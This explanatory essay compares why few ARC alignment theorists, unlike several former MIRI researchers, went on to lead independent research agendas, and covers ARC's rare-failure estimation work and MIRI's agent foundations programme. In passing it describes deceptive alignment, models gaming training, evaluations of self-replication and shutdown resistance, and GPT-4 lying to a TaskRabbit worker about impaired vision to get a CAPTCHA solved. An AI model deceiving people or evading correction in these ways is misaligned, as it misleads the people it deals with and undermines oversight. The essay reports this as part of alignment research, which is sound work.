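# Why worst-case alignment theory at the Alignment Research Center produced few independent research agendas

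## ARC, MIRI and what counts as an independent research agenda

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in April 2021. A small number of theorists have worked there since. Few of them seem to have gone on to lead theoretical programmes of their own, whereas several former researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley institute, have done so. Explaining this difference first requires a description of what the two groups do and a rule for deciding what counts as a programme of one's own.

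### Alignment and the theory of it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that training adjusts until the model's outputs score well. This training rewards what a model does, regardless of why it does it. *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, an overview by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), starts from this problem. Machine-learning systems can show goal-directed behaviour, but it is hard to understand or control what they are "trying" to do, and a powerful model that was trying to deceive people could do great harm. ARC aims to train such models to be helpful and honest instead, a goal it calls intent alignment.

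Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good intent. A model might behave well because that is the surest way to avoid modification, then pursue something else once it is in use. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Its outputs during training could match those of an honest model. In 2026, Christiano described the related danger that developers who penalise bad behaviour may end up with a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty.

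Much alignment research is experimental, in that researchers train or prompt a model, measure what it does and adjust their methods. Theorists instead produce precise problem statements, algorithms on paper, cases in which those algorithms would fail, definitions, conjectures and sometimes proofs. ARC's theorists are unusually strict about failure cases and drop an algorithm once they can see any plausible way it could fail.

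*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of the kind of problem that results. Suppose a developer wants to make sure that a model *M*, which turns an input *x* into an output, never does anything catastrophic. The developer first builds a detector *C*, perhaps out of other AI models, that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Two searches then run against each other. One looks for situations in which the model misbehaves, by finding a distribution of inputs that makes the average value of *C*(*M*(*x*)) as high as possible. The other adjusts *M* to make that average as low as possible.

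Rare failures are hard to catch if the developer estimates the failure rate by running the model on random inputs. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials will miss the failure 99.9% of the time, and the developer will have no failures to train against. ARC's theorists want to calculate the failure rate from the model's internal structure instead. Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such a calculation can be at least as accurate as sampling while using the same amount of computation. Neyman and colleagues call it a semi-formalization of the belief behind their work. They report progress for simple layered networks with random parameters and for trained two-layer networks, both far smaller than commercial models.

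The conjecture is one part of a longer plan, which Winer (2026) outlines in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, noting that he does not speak for the whole organisation. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and turn that structure into advice for an estimator program. They would then use the estimator and a description of the inputs the model will meet to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower it. The plan does not require anyone to have seen the model fail. The theorists do not yet have the estimator, and Winer presents the plan as a hope.

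### ARC from 2021 to 2026

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. He had been one of the main architects of its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. On 26 April he announced ARC, where he was then working alone on theory. He hoped to build a small team of theorists, and expected later to test the resulting techniques and help AI companies adopt them. In December 2021 he published a long report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. That report was the main public statement of ARC's research programme for the next few years.

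A second team formed in 2022, when Beth Barnes came from OpenAI to start ARC Evals, which tested existing models for dangerous abilities. Its best-known early evaluation was of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The team tested whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and run phishing attacks. In one supervised exercise, GPT-4 hired a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to have impaired vision when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The team concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it had tested did not seem able to replicate on their own and become hard to shut down.

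The two teams soon separated. According to METR's list of updates, ARC Evals' planned departure from ARC was announced on 19 September 2023, and its new name, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), on 4 December. The theorists, known until then as ARC Theory, kept the name ARC.

Four months later, on 16 April 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, named ARC's founder, Christiano, Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Commerce announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, above all for abilities that bear on national security. That work is much closer to what METR does than to ARC's theory.

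ARC continued without him as its leader. In 2025 its researchers reorganised their work around the goal of beating random sampling. Neyman wrote that ARC made faster conceptual and theoretical progress that year than at any other time since he first arrived as an intern in 2022.

Christiano announced his return as executive director on 4 August 2026. He said he would spend most of the following six months on ARC's research and that the organisation would probably grow fast. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

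He also has roles outside ARC. He remains an adviser at the government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He was still running ARC in mid-November, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduced him as its head in *Paul Christiano*.

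The organisation he came back to is very small. In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Harshita Khera ran operations, and Christiano sat on the board with Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. Ten months earlier, Hilton, Lecomte, Wu and Winer had signed the post on competing with sampling, along with Eric Neyman and George Robinson, who were not among the full-time researchers listed in September. In a group this small, one person staying or leaving can change any percentage a great deal.

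### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, two decades before ARC, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to think that future systems could become superintelligent and endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that risk. It took its present name in January 2013. Its best-known technical programme is agent foundations, mathematical research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's theorists mostly used logic and decision theory to study idealised reasoners, whereas ARC's begin from neural networks trained by present methods. The two circles overlapped, and Christiano co-wrote a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky and others on how programs could cooperate in the prisoner's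 dilemma. In 2023 MIRI shifted its priorities towards policy and public communication, and it now argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

### A test for independence

A research agenda, in the sense that matters here, is a stated problem, a proposed route to solving it and a sequence of work along that route, pursued over years. An agenda is an independent descendant of a group if it meets four conditions:

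1. A former member of the group leads it.
2. It has its own problem statement.
3. Its leader pursues it outside the group.
4. It has lasted at least a year.

By this test, ARC would count as an independent agenda descended from OpenAI. Christiano had led a team there, he stated his own problem and pursued it elsewhere, and the work has gone on for more than five years. But in 2016, the year before he joined OpenAI, he had already written about how to align systems built with ordinary machine learning. The test therefore establishes where an agenda's leader once worked, but not whether the leader learned the ideas there. The same caution applies to people who spent time at MIRI.

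Most of the hard cases depend on whose problem the work addresses. If a theorist left ARC for a university and proved the matching sampling principle for a new class of networks, the work would be valuable, but it would still address ARC's problem. The line is not sharp, because every agenda borrows something from the place its leader came from. A useful check is whether the work would still have a purpose if the parent group gave up its problem. The requirement that a former member lead the work excludes another large class of cases, in which a theorist joins a company's alignment team and contributes to a programme that someone else directs.

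Requiring that the work happen outside the group undercounts originality in any group that keeps its people and lets them change course. ARC's change of direction in 2025 gave its researchers a new and more concrete goal, and Christiano, who was then working for the government, is not among the six people who signed the post that set it out. This might well have counted as a new agenda if the same people had done it at another organization, but it doesn't count because they did it at ARC.

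The one-year minimum also disadvantages ARC more than MIRI. It excludes summer projects and announcements that came to nothing, but nobody who left ARC after early December 2025 can have met it yet, while MIRI's former staff have had far longer. The four conditions don't measure an agenda's quality, so a mistaken programme counts if someone has led it independently for a year.

### Why METR does not settle the matter

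On a literal reading, METR's work counts as an independent research agenda. Barnes had been a member of ARC, and the organisation she founded studies its own problem, whether AI models have dangerous abilities and whether their developers can control them. It has been independent since December 2023 and is thriving. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That autumn its staff reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report, and one of them spent three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

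METR's staff test models, examine companies' safeguards and advise governments, but none of this is alignment theory. METR also didn't grow out of the theory team's research, according to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) by David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He says the evaluators' work was "completely separate" from the theorists', and that the two groups shared an organisation only for convenience. Matolcsi is a critic of ARC's plans, but ARC's staff recommended his posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, which makes a serious error about the organisation's structure less likely.

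He arrived a month after the announcement that the evaluators would leave, so he cannot have seen firsthand how the teams worked together in 2022 and early 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce credited Christiano with launching the evaluation work, and METR, in *Paul Christiano*, says it began as a project of ARC and lists him as a former board member and technical adviser. Christiano and ARC, which housed both teams, connected the two. But Barnes had come from OpenAI to start the evaluations team, and the tests her group ran on GPT-4 did not depend on any result in ARC's theory.

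METR is good evidence that ARC could incubate a new organisation, but it is very weak evidence about whether training in ARC's kind of theory prepares people to start theoretical agendas. Counting METR as a success of that training would hide the contrast with MIRI that needs explaining.

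## Where ARC's theoretical researchers went, and the reasons they gave

Public sources name only nine people who worked on ARC's theory as more than visitors. In September 2026, five of them were at ARC, including Christiano, who had left and come back. David Matolcsi worked at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules on AI. George Robinson was working independently, trying to extend ARC's research. Mark Xu and Eric Neyman had left, and any new jobs they have taken do not seem to be public. None of the nine appears to lead an independent research agenda.

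### The theorists and their visitors

The team stayed small for years. In early 2022 ARC had two research staff, Christiano and Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more. By June 2023 Jacob Hilton had become the third permanent member, and the number of temporary members had recently varied from zero to three. The table uses the earliest and latest dates that public sources support, so some people may have started earlier or stayed longer.

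| Person | Time at ARC | Role | Next post | Independent agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2021 to April 2024; again since August 2026 | Founder and head | US AI Safety Institute, then ARC again | No; he tested models for the government |
| Mark Xu | By December 2021 to at least September 2024 | Permanent researcher | Unknown | None known |
| Jacob Hilton | Since June 2023 or earlier | Permanent researcher, now vice-president of research | Still at ARC | Has not left |
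| Eric Neyman | Intern in 2022; researcher until at least May 2026 | Researcher | Unknown | None known |
| David Matolcsi | October 2023 to January 2025 | Researcher | European AI Office | No; he works in regulation |
| Victor Lecomte | Since November 2025 or earlier | Researcher | Still at ARC | Has not left |
| Wilson Wu | Since November 2025 or earlier | Researcher | Still at ARC | Has not left |
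| Mike Winer | Since November 2025 or earlier | Affiliate, then full-time researcher | Still at ARC | Has not left |
| George Robinson | By November 2025 to mid-2026 | Researcher | Independent, in London | No; he works on ARC's problem, and left under a year ago |
| Gabe Wu | 2024 | Visitor | Unknown | None known |
| Zihao Chen, Jiawei Li, Michael Sklar, Jacob Stavrianos | Unknown | Visitors or collaborators | Unknown | None known |

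The table probably omits some visitors, because ARC's website lists only current staff. ARC credits Chen, Li, Sklar and Stavrianos in one list of researchers, visitors and collaborators, without saying who was which. Hilton (2025, *Low probability estimation*) says he worked on experiments with language models with Gabe Wu, a visitor who is not the Wilson Wu now on the staff.

Visits are also weak evidence of how training at ARC affects a researcher. They typically last ten weeks, according to ARC, and some are shorter. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week stay by a researcher with a background in statistical physics, who worked on small projects chosen to suit that background. If a former visitor later led a research programme, ARC's method would deserve only a small part of the credit. The physicist's host was Winer, then a postdoctoral researcher at the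 Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with an official ARC affiliation. Less than a year later, Winer was one of ARC's five full-time researchers.

The nine staff are a better group to judge by, but most of them have had no chance to found an independent agenda. Hilton, Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer have not left. Robinson left within the past seven months, and Neyman was still on ARC's list in May. That leaves Matolcsi, who left almost two years ago, Christiano, who spent more than two years away from running ARC, and perhaps Xu, whose leaving date is unclear. The claim that nobody from ARC's theory team founded an independent agenda therefore rests on two or three people. If every departing theorist had a one-in-three chance of founding one, there would still be about a 30% chance that none of three did.

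### What happened to Neyman, Robinson and Xu

ARC removed Neyman and Robinson from its list of researchers between May and September 2026, in Robinson's case because he had left. MATS, a programme that pairs fellows with mentors in AI safety, describes him in *George Robinson* as an independent researcher "formerly at the Alignment Research Center". He doesn't seem to have given a public reason for leaving.

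It is less clear whether Neyman left. He is not on ARC's September list, but the list covers only full-time researchers, so he could have left, gone part-time or taken leave. As of May 2026, he described himself on his public profile as working at ARC, and MATS also presents him as an ARC researcher in *Eric Neyman*. He has written about politics in a personal capacity, including appeals for donations, and he posted an anonymous acquaintance's piece about state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Nothing public connects these interests with his absence from the list, which neither he nor ARC seems to have explained.

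The most important gap in the public record concerns Xu, who was ARC's second researcher and, with Christiano, one of the two people who thought most about its overall direction. His last ARC post under his own name, on estimating the risk of rare failures in neural networks, appeared in September 2024. He did not sign the November 2025 post on competing with sampling, and he was not on the staff list in September 2026. No public account of his departure or current work has turned up. If he is leading an unpublicised theoretical programme, the conclusion that ARC has no independent descendants would be wrong.

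### The closest thing to a counterexample

Robinson comes closest to passing the test. He wants to lead a research effort in London, and MATS has given him a stream in its winter 2026 programme to supervise fellows. He is now a member of the London Initiative for Safe AI. Before ARC, he was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford.

The projects he offers start from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), on which he was a joint first author. The paper estimates the average output, over random inputs, of the random layered networks on which ARC had already reported progress. If each layer has *n* neurons, running the network once takes on the order of *n*² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to get the typical error down to ε, so it takes on the order of *n*²/ε² operations in total.

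The new method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer of the network changes it, without running the network on any inputs. The description consists of cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means and covariances and continues with terms that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping more terms makes the answer more accurate but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, and for sufficiently small errors, the method takes on the order of *n*/ε² operations, a saving by a factor of *n*. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their estimates were in some cases more than 100 times better than sampling for the same computation. The proof covers only a restricted class of activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, and the networks are untrained.

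Robinson's fellows can apply the same idea to other quantities that people normally estimate with random methods. They can also look for heuristic explanations of mathematical statements, which are formal but unproved arguments for why the statements are true. A third option is to work on the general theory of such arguments. He prefers applicants who can do productive research without a formal problem statement, which suggests he wants more than routine extensions of the paper.

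He meets the first and third conditions for an independent agenda, because he is a former member of ARC and leads the work outside it. But he is working on ARC's problem. MATS describes his planned London effort as "supporting this agenda", and describes his approach in nearly the same words as ARC's in its profile of Neyman. If ARC gave up on estimating what networks do from their structure, most of the stream would lose its purpose as alignment research, though the part about mathematical statements might survive as mathematics. He also cannot meet the one-year minimum before mid-2027, and by then he may have developed a problem of his own.

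Matolcsi has a weaker claim to an independent research agenda. He has published a short sequence of essays on where prior probabilities come from, what probabilities are, and how ethics should treat an infinite universe. He chose these theoretical questions himself, but he works full-time in regulation, and the essays don't amount to a programme of alignment research pursued over years.

### Why Matolcsi stayed, and why he left

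A researcher's reason for leaving should affect what they do next. Someone who leaves for more attractive work but still believes in the agenda might later return to it or pursue it elsewhere, while someone who no longer thinks the work is worth doing has a reason to start a rival agenda.

Only one of ARC's theorists has explained a departure at length. In *If you don't believe in your work, consider looking for other options*, Matolcsi (2025) corrects his earlier statement that he had become sceptical by the time he left. He had been very sceptical from the beginning, largely for the reasons he later published. At first he thought he should stay anyway, because either his colleagues would convince him that the agenda was sound, or he would show that it was not and several able people could then move to something better.

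He thinks this was somewhat reasonable for about six months. By then the arguments were going in circles. He could not persuade Christiano and Xu, they could not persuade him, and he could not reproduce their answers on his own. Eight months in, two friends visited him in California and noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He was ashamed of it. He now thinks he should have resigned then, but he stayed for another seven months.

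Matolcsi blames this on cowardice, though the fear he describes was practical. He was bad at programming, and his earlier attempts to improve had gone poorly. He thought of himself as a mathematician and wanted to keep working on AI safety, but the few other places where a mathematician could do so looked even less promising to him than ARC. Then he began spending his afternoons reading papers and long blog posts from other branches of AI safety, and after a few months he saw that he had useful skills besides mathematics. When he finally applied for jobs, the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute made him offers, and he thought Redwood Research probably would too.

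It takes both motives to explain this departure. He had hardly any belief to lose and stayed for 15 months anyway, so loss of belief doesn't explain why he left when he did. Better options do, but he would have had much less reason to look for them if he had thought his work was useful. Working conditions played no part. He describes ARC as a very good workplace, with kind colleagues who listened to his doubts.

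Matolcsi expected not to enjoy working at the AI Office, and accepted the job as something of a personal sacrifice because he thought it was important. About a year and a half after his job search, he wrote that he had been very wrong, and that he enjoyed regulatory enforcement more than any of his previous roles, including mathematical research. He had assumed that research was the most interesting kind of work without having seriously tried any other. His enjoyment of the work may help explain why he hasn't gone back, but he discovered it only after he left.

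Matolcsi also considered running simple experiments with Hungarian friends who could program, putting together a curriculum on the practical safety research he liked, making grants, investigating questions across the whole field, and becoming a journalist or blogger. The only theoretical option was work on acausal trade, the idea that agents who cannot communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about one another. He did not list a rival mathematical approach to aligning neural networks. One might have expected him to start a new programme, since he had a detailed critique of ARC's agenda and the training to attempt an alternative, but his doubts led him to leave alignment theory altogether.

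He says the colleagues who stayed either judged ARC's chances differently than he did or worked on narrower questions, where deferring to others about the overall plan can be reasonable. In an account of late 2025, the visiting physicist describes spending days at a whiteboard with colleagues on hard combinatorics problems, which gives some support to the second possibility. People can enjoy and complete such work without settling whether it will align a superintelligence.

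Matolcsi also left at a low point, just after ARC's main experimental test of its ideas had produced disappointing results. In that test, Gabe Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare word, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method inspired by ARC's approach did better than plain sampling but worse than a method that samples inputs that make the rare word more likely and then corrects for the bias. Matolcsi considered this a negative but inconclusive result for the agenda. The faster progress that Neyman reported came later in 2025, and Robinson left after it. Robinson is still working on the agenda, so he probably did not leave because he had stopped believing in it.

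### Leaving without losing belief

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a collection of his short posts, Xu urged alignment researchers to think hard about moving to more practical safety work. He was then at ARC, spent most of his time trying to advance its agenda, and hoped that it might one day solve "the entire problem". His advice was therefore about where an additional researcher would do the most good, and did not depend on ARC being wrong. Without knowing where he went later, we can't tell whether he followed his own advice.

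Christiano is a clearer case of someone leaving for other work. He served as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its successor. He still believed in ARC's research during that time, and was a joint senior author of the May 2026 paper, under ARC's name, three months before he announced his return. He still works for the government one day a week.

When he came back, he wrote that the safety community undervalues the kind of work ARC does. He argued that most current alignment research tries to shape how models generalise from their training, prevent them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. He thinks highly of this research but worries that it could all fail at once. Methods for shaping generalisation, for example, would not help if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. He saw a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before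 AI is broadly superhuman. People would then have perhaps months or years to find a new approach, and he considers ARC's the most promising candidate.

He was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this, so he had an interest in making the case, but he also gave a strong argument against joining. In the other 70–80% of cases, he told a reader, existing methods could work in principle, but AI might still take over because developers implement them badly. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, and thought technical people should by default work on reducing that risk. He estimated that ARC's benefit would be modest in absolute terms, for example lowering the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%, though that would be a lot for a group of five to achieve. A theorist who was only slightly more pessimistic about ARC's chances, or slightly more optimistic about practical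 work, could reach the opposite conclusion about where to go.

The appeal of other work is therefore a credible cause, and even the person with most reason to play it down accepts the reasoning behind it. ARC's office is also inside Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley. A guide told the visiting physicist that some fifteen to twenty safety organisations were based there, including Redwood Research. Staff from different groups eat together and discuss their projects, so a theorist with doubts could have found more practical work nearby.

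But practical safety work and government posts were also open to mathematicians from other theoretical groups. The appeal of these jobs can explain a difference between ARC and MIRI only if it was stronger for ARC's researchers, or stronger at the time they left. Timing may have mattered, because Christiano and Matolcsi both joined government bodies that did not exist when ARC began.

### Whether a new theory programme could have found support

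A theorist starting a programme needed little more than a salary and preferably somewhere to work, because theory requires little computing. Christiano began ARC alone, but he had an established reputation in the field. Funders would have taken a much larger risk by backing a mathematician who had spent 15 months at ARC and did not believe in its main idea.

There is no direct evidence that a former ARC theorist applied for money for a new programme and failed to get it. Matolcsi thought that funding could probably be found for the small experimental group he had considered starting in Hungary, and quoted someone who would probably give at least $100,000 in a year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers. That group would have quickly produced results that a donor could judge, whereas a new theoretical agenda might produce none for years. His remarks suggest that in 2024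 he felt held back more by a shortage of places doing mathematics he believed in than by a shortage of money.

Support for the field has grown since he left. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main backers included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money was for an established organisation to expand its research and field-building, so it is weak evidence about the prospects of a lone theorist. Individuals do apply to some of the same funders. One person who left MIRI in 2026 to do technical alignment research independently had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was waiting for a decision.

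In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, announced in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) that he would leave to start a nonprofit for alignment research. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to form a nonprofit called Sequent. This is probably the organisation Irving had in mind. Sequent plans to back a portfolio of neglected research bets to give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. A new theoretical agenda would fit that description well. Irving also knows ARC's research, since ARC thanks him for comments on one of its technical posts. It is not yet clear whether Sequent would pay a newcomer to pursue a separate programme or expect new staff to join its existing bets.

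MATS offers a smaller kind of support by providing fellows, so Robinson can have several people working on his problems without first building an organisation to employ them. The fellows can use MATS's London offices or those of the London Initiative for Safe AI. Alongside his stream, MATS lists many more empirical streams than theoretical ones. ARC takes visiting researchers all year and planned another round of hiring for late 2026, which makes staying or returning easier than starting again elsewhere for anyone who likes ARC's problem.

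Almost all of this support came too late for the researchers who left early. Matolcsi took his government job in January 2025, about a year and a half before Sequent appeared, and Christiano had left nine months before him. Robinson is the first known ARC theorist to leave under the new conditions, and the first to try to lead theoretical research outside ARC. One case cannot show that he did so because of better support. He is also continuing ARC's agenda, so with more money and more hosts, departing theorists may stay in theoretical research without finding a problem of their own.

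## How former MIRI researchers came to lead their own programmes

Of the seven obvious candidates for leaders of independent agendas descended from MIRI, only Abram Demski and Andrew Critch clearly worked on MIRI's staff and then led theoretical or conceptual research programmes elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy leads one too, but she was a MIRI associate, not a staff member. Evan Hubinger runs an experimental research team at an AI company. It is not established that Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor or Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has led a sustained alignment programme since leaving MIRI.

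| Person | Tie to MIRI | Work outside MIRI | Independent agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Staff until mid-2024 | When one agent can trust another | Yes |
| Andrew Critch | Staff; on leave from 2017 | Safety among many AI systems and institutions | Yes |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Funded research associate | Mathematical theory of learning agents | Yes, if an associate counts as a member |
| Evan Hubinger | Intern in 2018, later staff | Testing Anthropic's alignment methods | Yes, but experimental |
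| Scott Garrabrant | Staff until mid-2024 | Planned to continue independently | Not established |
| Jessica Taylor | Staff until 2017 | Independent by November 2017 | Not established |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Staff from June 2017 | Unclear | Not established |
| John Wentworth | None as an employee | Theory of natural abstractions | Yes, but he is not a former member |

### Demski and the problem of trust

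Demski's main programme is about what MIRI's theorists call tiling. An agent tiles if it preserves some property, such as a safety constraint, when it can modify itself or build a successor. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski described the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another. He wants to know when AI systems will choose to keep their safety properties, and when people are justified in trusting them.

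The difficulty is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal system *T*, and is deciding whether to build a successor that also reasons in *T*. The agent cannot check every future proof in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever *T* proves is true. This means *T* must prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for each statement φ. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for statements that it can already prove. If *T* proved it for every φ, *T* would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker one, so the systems would get weaker with each generation.

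Theorists at MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and it was the subject of the institute's first research workshop, in November 2012. Logic was the natural place to start because it, unlike probability theory, already had tools for studying systems that refer to themselves. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* that Taylor, Benya Fallenstein and Paul Christiano (who later founded ARC) did the research at MIRI that let probabilistic agents represent themselves.

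Demski has kept working on the problem since he left. His 2024 paper *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a separate class of actions, whose effects the agent knows for certain. The 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, dropped that assumption and gave any action some subjective probability of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). He ran a project with four mentees in spring 2025, two of whom became his co-authors on the first paper. MATS's *Abram Demski* gives his current post as research scientist at AFFINE.

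Demski easily meets three of the four conditions, as a former MIRI member who has led the work outside MIRI for more than two years. The fourth condition, having his own problem, is less clearly met, because MIRI was already studying tiling when he attended his first workshop there in July 2013. George Robinson, who left ARC in 2026, failed the test because he was still working on ARC's problem, and it would be unfair to judge Demski less strictly.

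Demski differs from Robinson in two ways. He has extended the original question about self-modifying machines to the trust that people place in AI systems. He also still saw a purpose in the work after MIRI's leaders stopped supporting it in 2024, which shows that his agenda can survive its parent group giving up the problem. Nobody can test Robinson's agenda this way while ARC continues. A stricter reader could still decide that Demski's agenda is not independent, which would leave Critch as the only former MIRI staff member with a clear claim to one.

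### Critch, Kosoy and Hubinger

Critch first attended a MIRI workshop in April 2013, while at the University of California, Berkeley, and was on MIRI's staff by August 2016. He then took leave to help launch the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on large-scale risks. In March 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

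Critch's later agenda starts from a different problem from MIRI's, which makes him the clearest example of a researcher who left with a problem of his own. In a 2020 survey with David Krueger, he argued that aligning one AI system with one person is only the simplest case. Many people may share a system, and many systems may interact, so the overall outcome could be disastrous even if each system does what its owner wants. A proof that a single agent preserves its goals would not rule this out.

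Kosoy's agenda is at least as independent, but her tie to MIRI is weaker. She attended a workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015 while working for Metaqube. MIRI's *Our Team* lists her as a research associate, separately from the full-time researchers, and gives her occupation as algorithm engineer at another company.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and the AI systems people want. The theory would define what it means for two agents to be aligned and what a training process must achieve to produce an aligned one. Issa Rice's database *AI Watch*, last updated in May 2023, has a table of research agendas with their people and organisations. It lists Kosoy as the only person on her agenda and leaves the organisation blank, but it assigns embedded agency, the subject of Demski's best-known work with Garrabrant,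 to MIRI.

Hubinger was one of seven MIRI participants at a July 2018 workshop for research interns, and later joined MIRI's staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names him as head of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail, in part by training models to misbehave and checking whether standard safety training fixes them.

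Like METR, Hubinger's programme is a thriving empirical effort whose leader came from a theoretical institute. Counting it towards MIRI's total while leaving METR out of ARC's would bias the comparison. But Hubinger's team draws more directly on MIRI's research than METR does on ARC's theory. Hubinger and several colleagues introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in a 2019 paper on how training might produce a model with goals of its own, and his team now studies models built to behave like deceptively aligned ones. His career is good evidence that people trained in MIRI's theory can lead research, but because his programme is empirical, it is poor evidence about whether they go on to lead theoretical work.

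### Garrabrant, Taylor, Benson-Tilsen and Wentworth

Garrabrant produced more original theory than most of the others, but he did it at MIRI. His 2016 paper on logical induction, written with Critch, Taylor, Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats probabilities as market prices, which meet its criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. In 2020 he introduced Cartesian frames, a way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, and in 2021 he introduced finite factored sets, an approach to causality that replaces the usual graphs.

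The rule that excludes ARC's 2025 change of direction must also exclude these cases. MIRI announced that it expected Garrabrant to continue as an independent researcher after June 2024, but this was only a plan at the time, so it does not count as a year of work.

Taylor had helped lead a second MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which the institute published in July 2016. It covered how to align systems that resemble existing machine learning, so it was closer to ARC's later interests than most of MIRI's work. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI scaled the agenda back a year later because Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and Critch was on leave. Taylor attended a MIRI workshop that November as an independent researcher. The agenda had four named leads, and losing three people was enough to stall it, so having few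 researchers was a problem at MIRI as well.

Benson-Tilsen helped with the logical induction paper before he joined MIRI's staff in June 2017. There he worked on rational agency, including how an agent should reason about what would happen if it chose differently. There is too little evidence that he later led an alignment programme to count him among the researchers who did.

Wentworth took up questions that MIRI had made prominent, but he didn't learn his trade as a MIRI employee. His theory of natural abstractions concerns why different minds might settle on the same concepts, such as "tree", and how to translate between the concepts of one system and those of another. This bears directly on embedded agency, because an agent that is part of the world must use concepts much simpler than the world itself. Someone who had managed MIRI's communications team left MIRI in early 2026 and is now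 studying the theory with him full-time.

### Problem lists, workshops and a forum

MIRI published its problems early and in a form that outsiders could use. Soares was the main author of its first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. In late 2018 Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, which reorganised many of the same problems around one difficulty. Textbook theories place an agent outside its environment, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. A mathematician could take one problem from either document and ignore the rest, without having to accept a particular solution.

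MIRI's *Research Workshops* covers 27 meetings between November 2012 and July 2018. Six were introductory workshops held between May and August 2015, each on one topic from the agenda:

- Three covered decision theory, including how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choice.
- Two covered logical uncertainty, the problem that logical induction later addressed.
- One covered Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself.

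Participants discussed the open problems, began projects together and usually wrote up what they had started. Some earlier workshops were much longer. The 2014 paper on cooperation between programs in the prisoner's dilemma grew out of a three-week workshop in April 2013, whose twelve participants included Christiano, Critch and Taylor.

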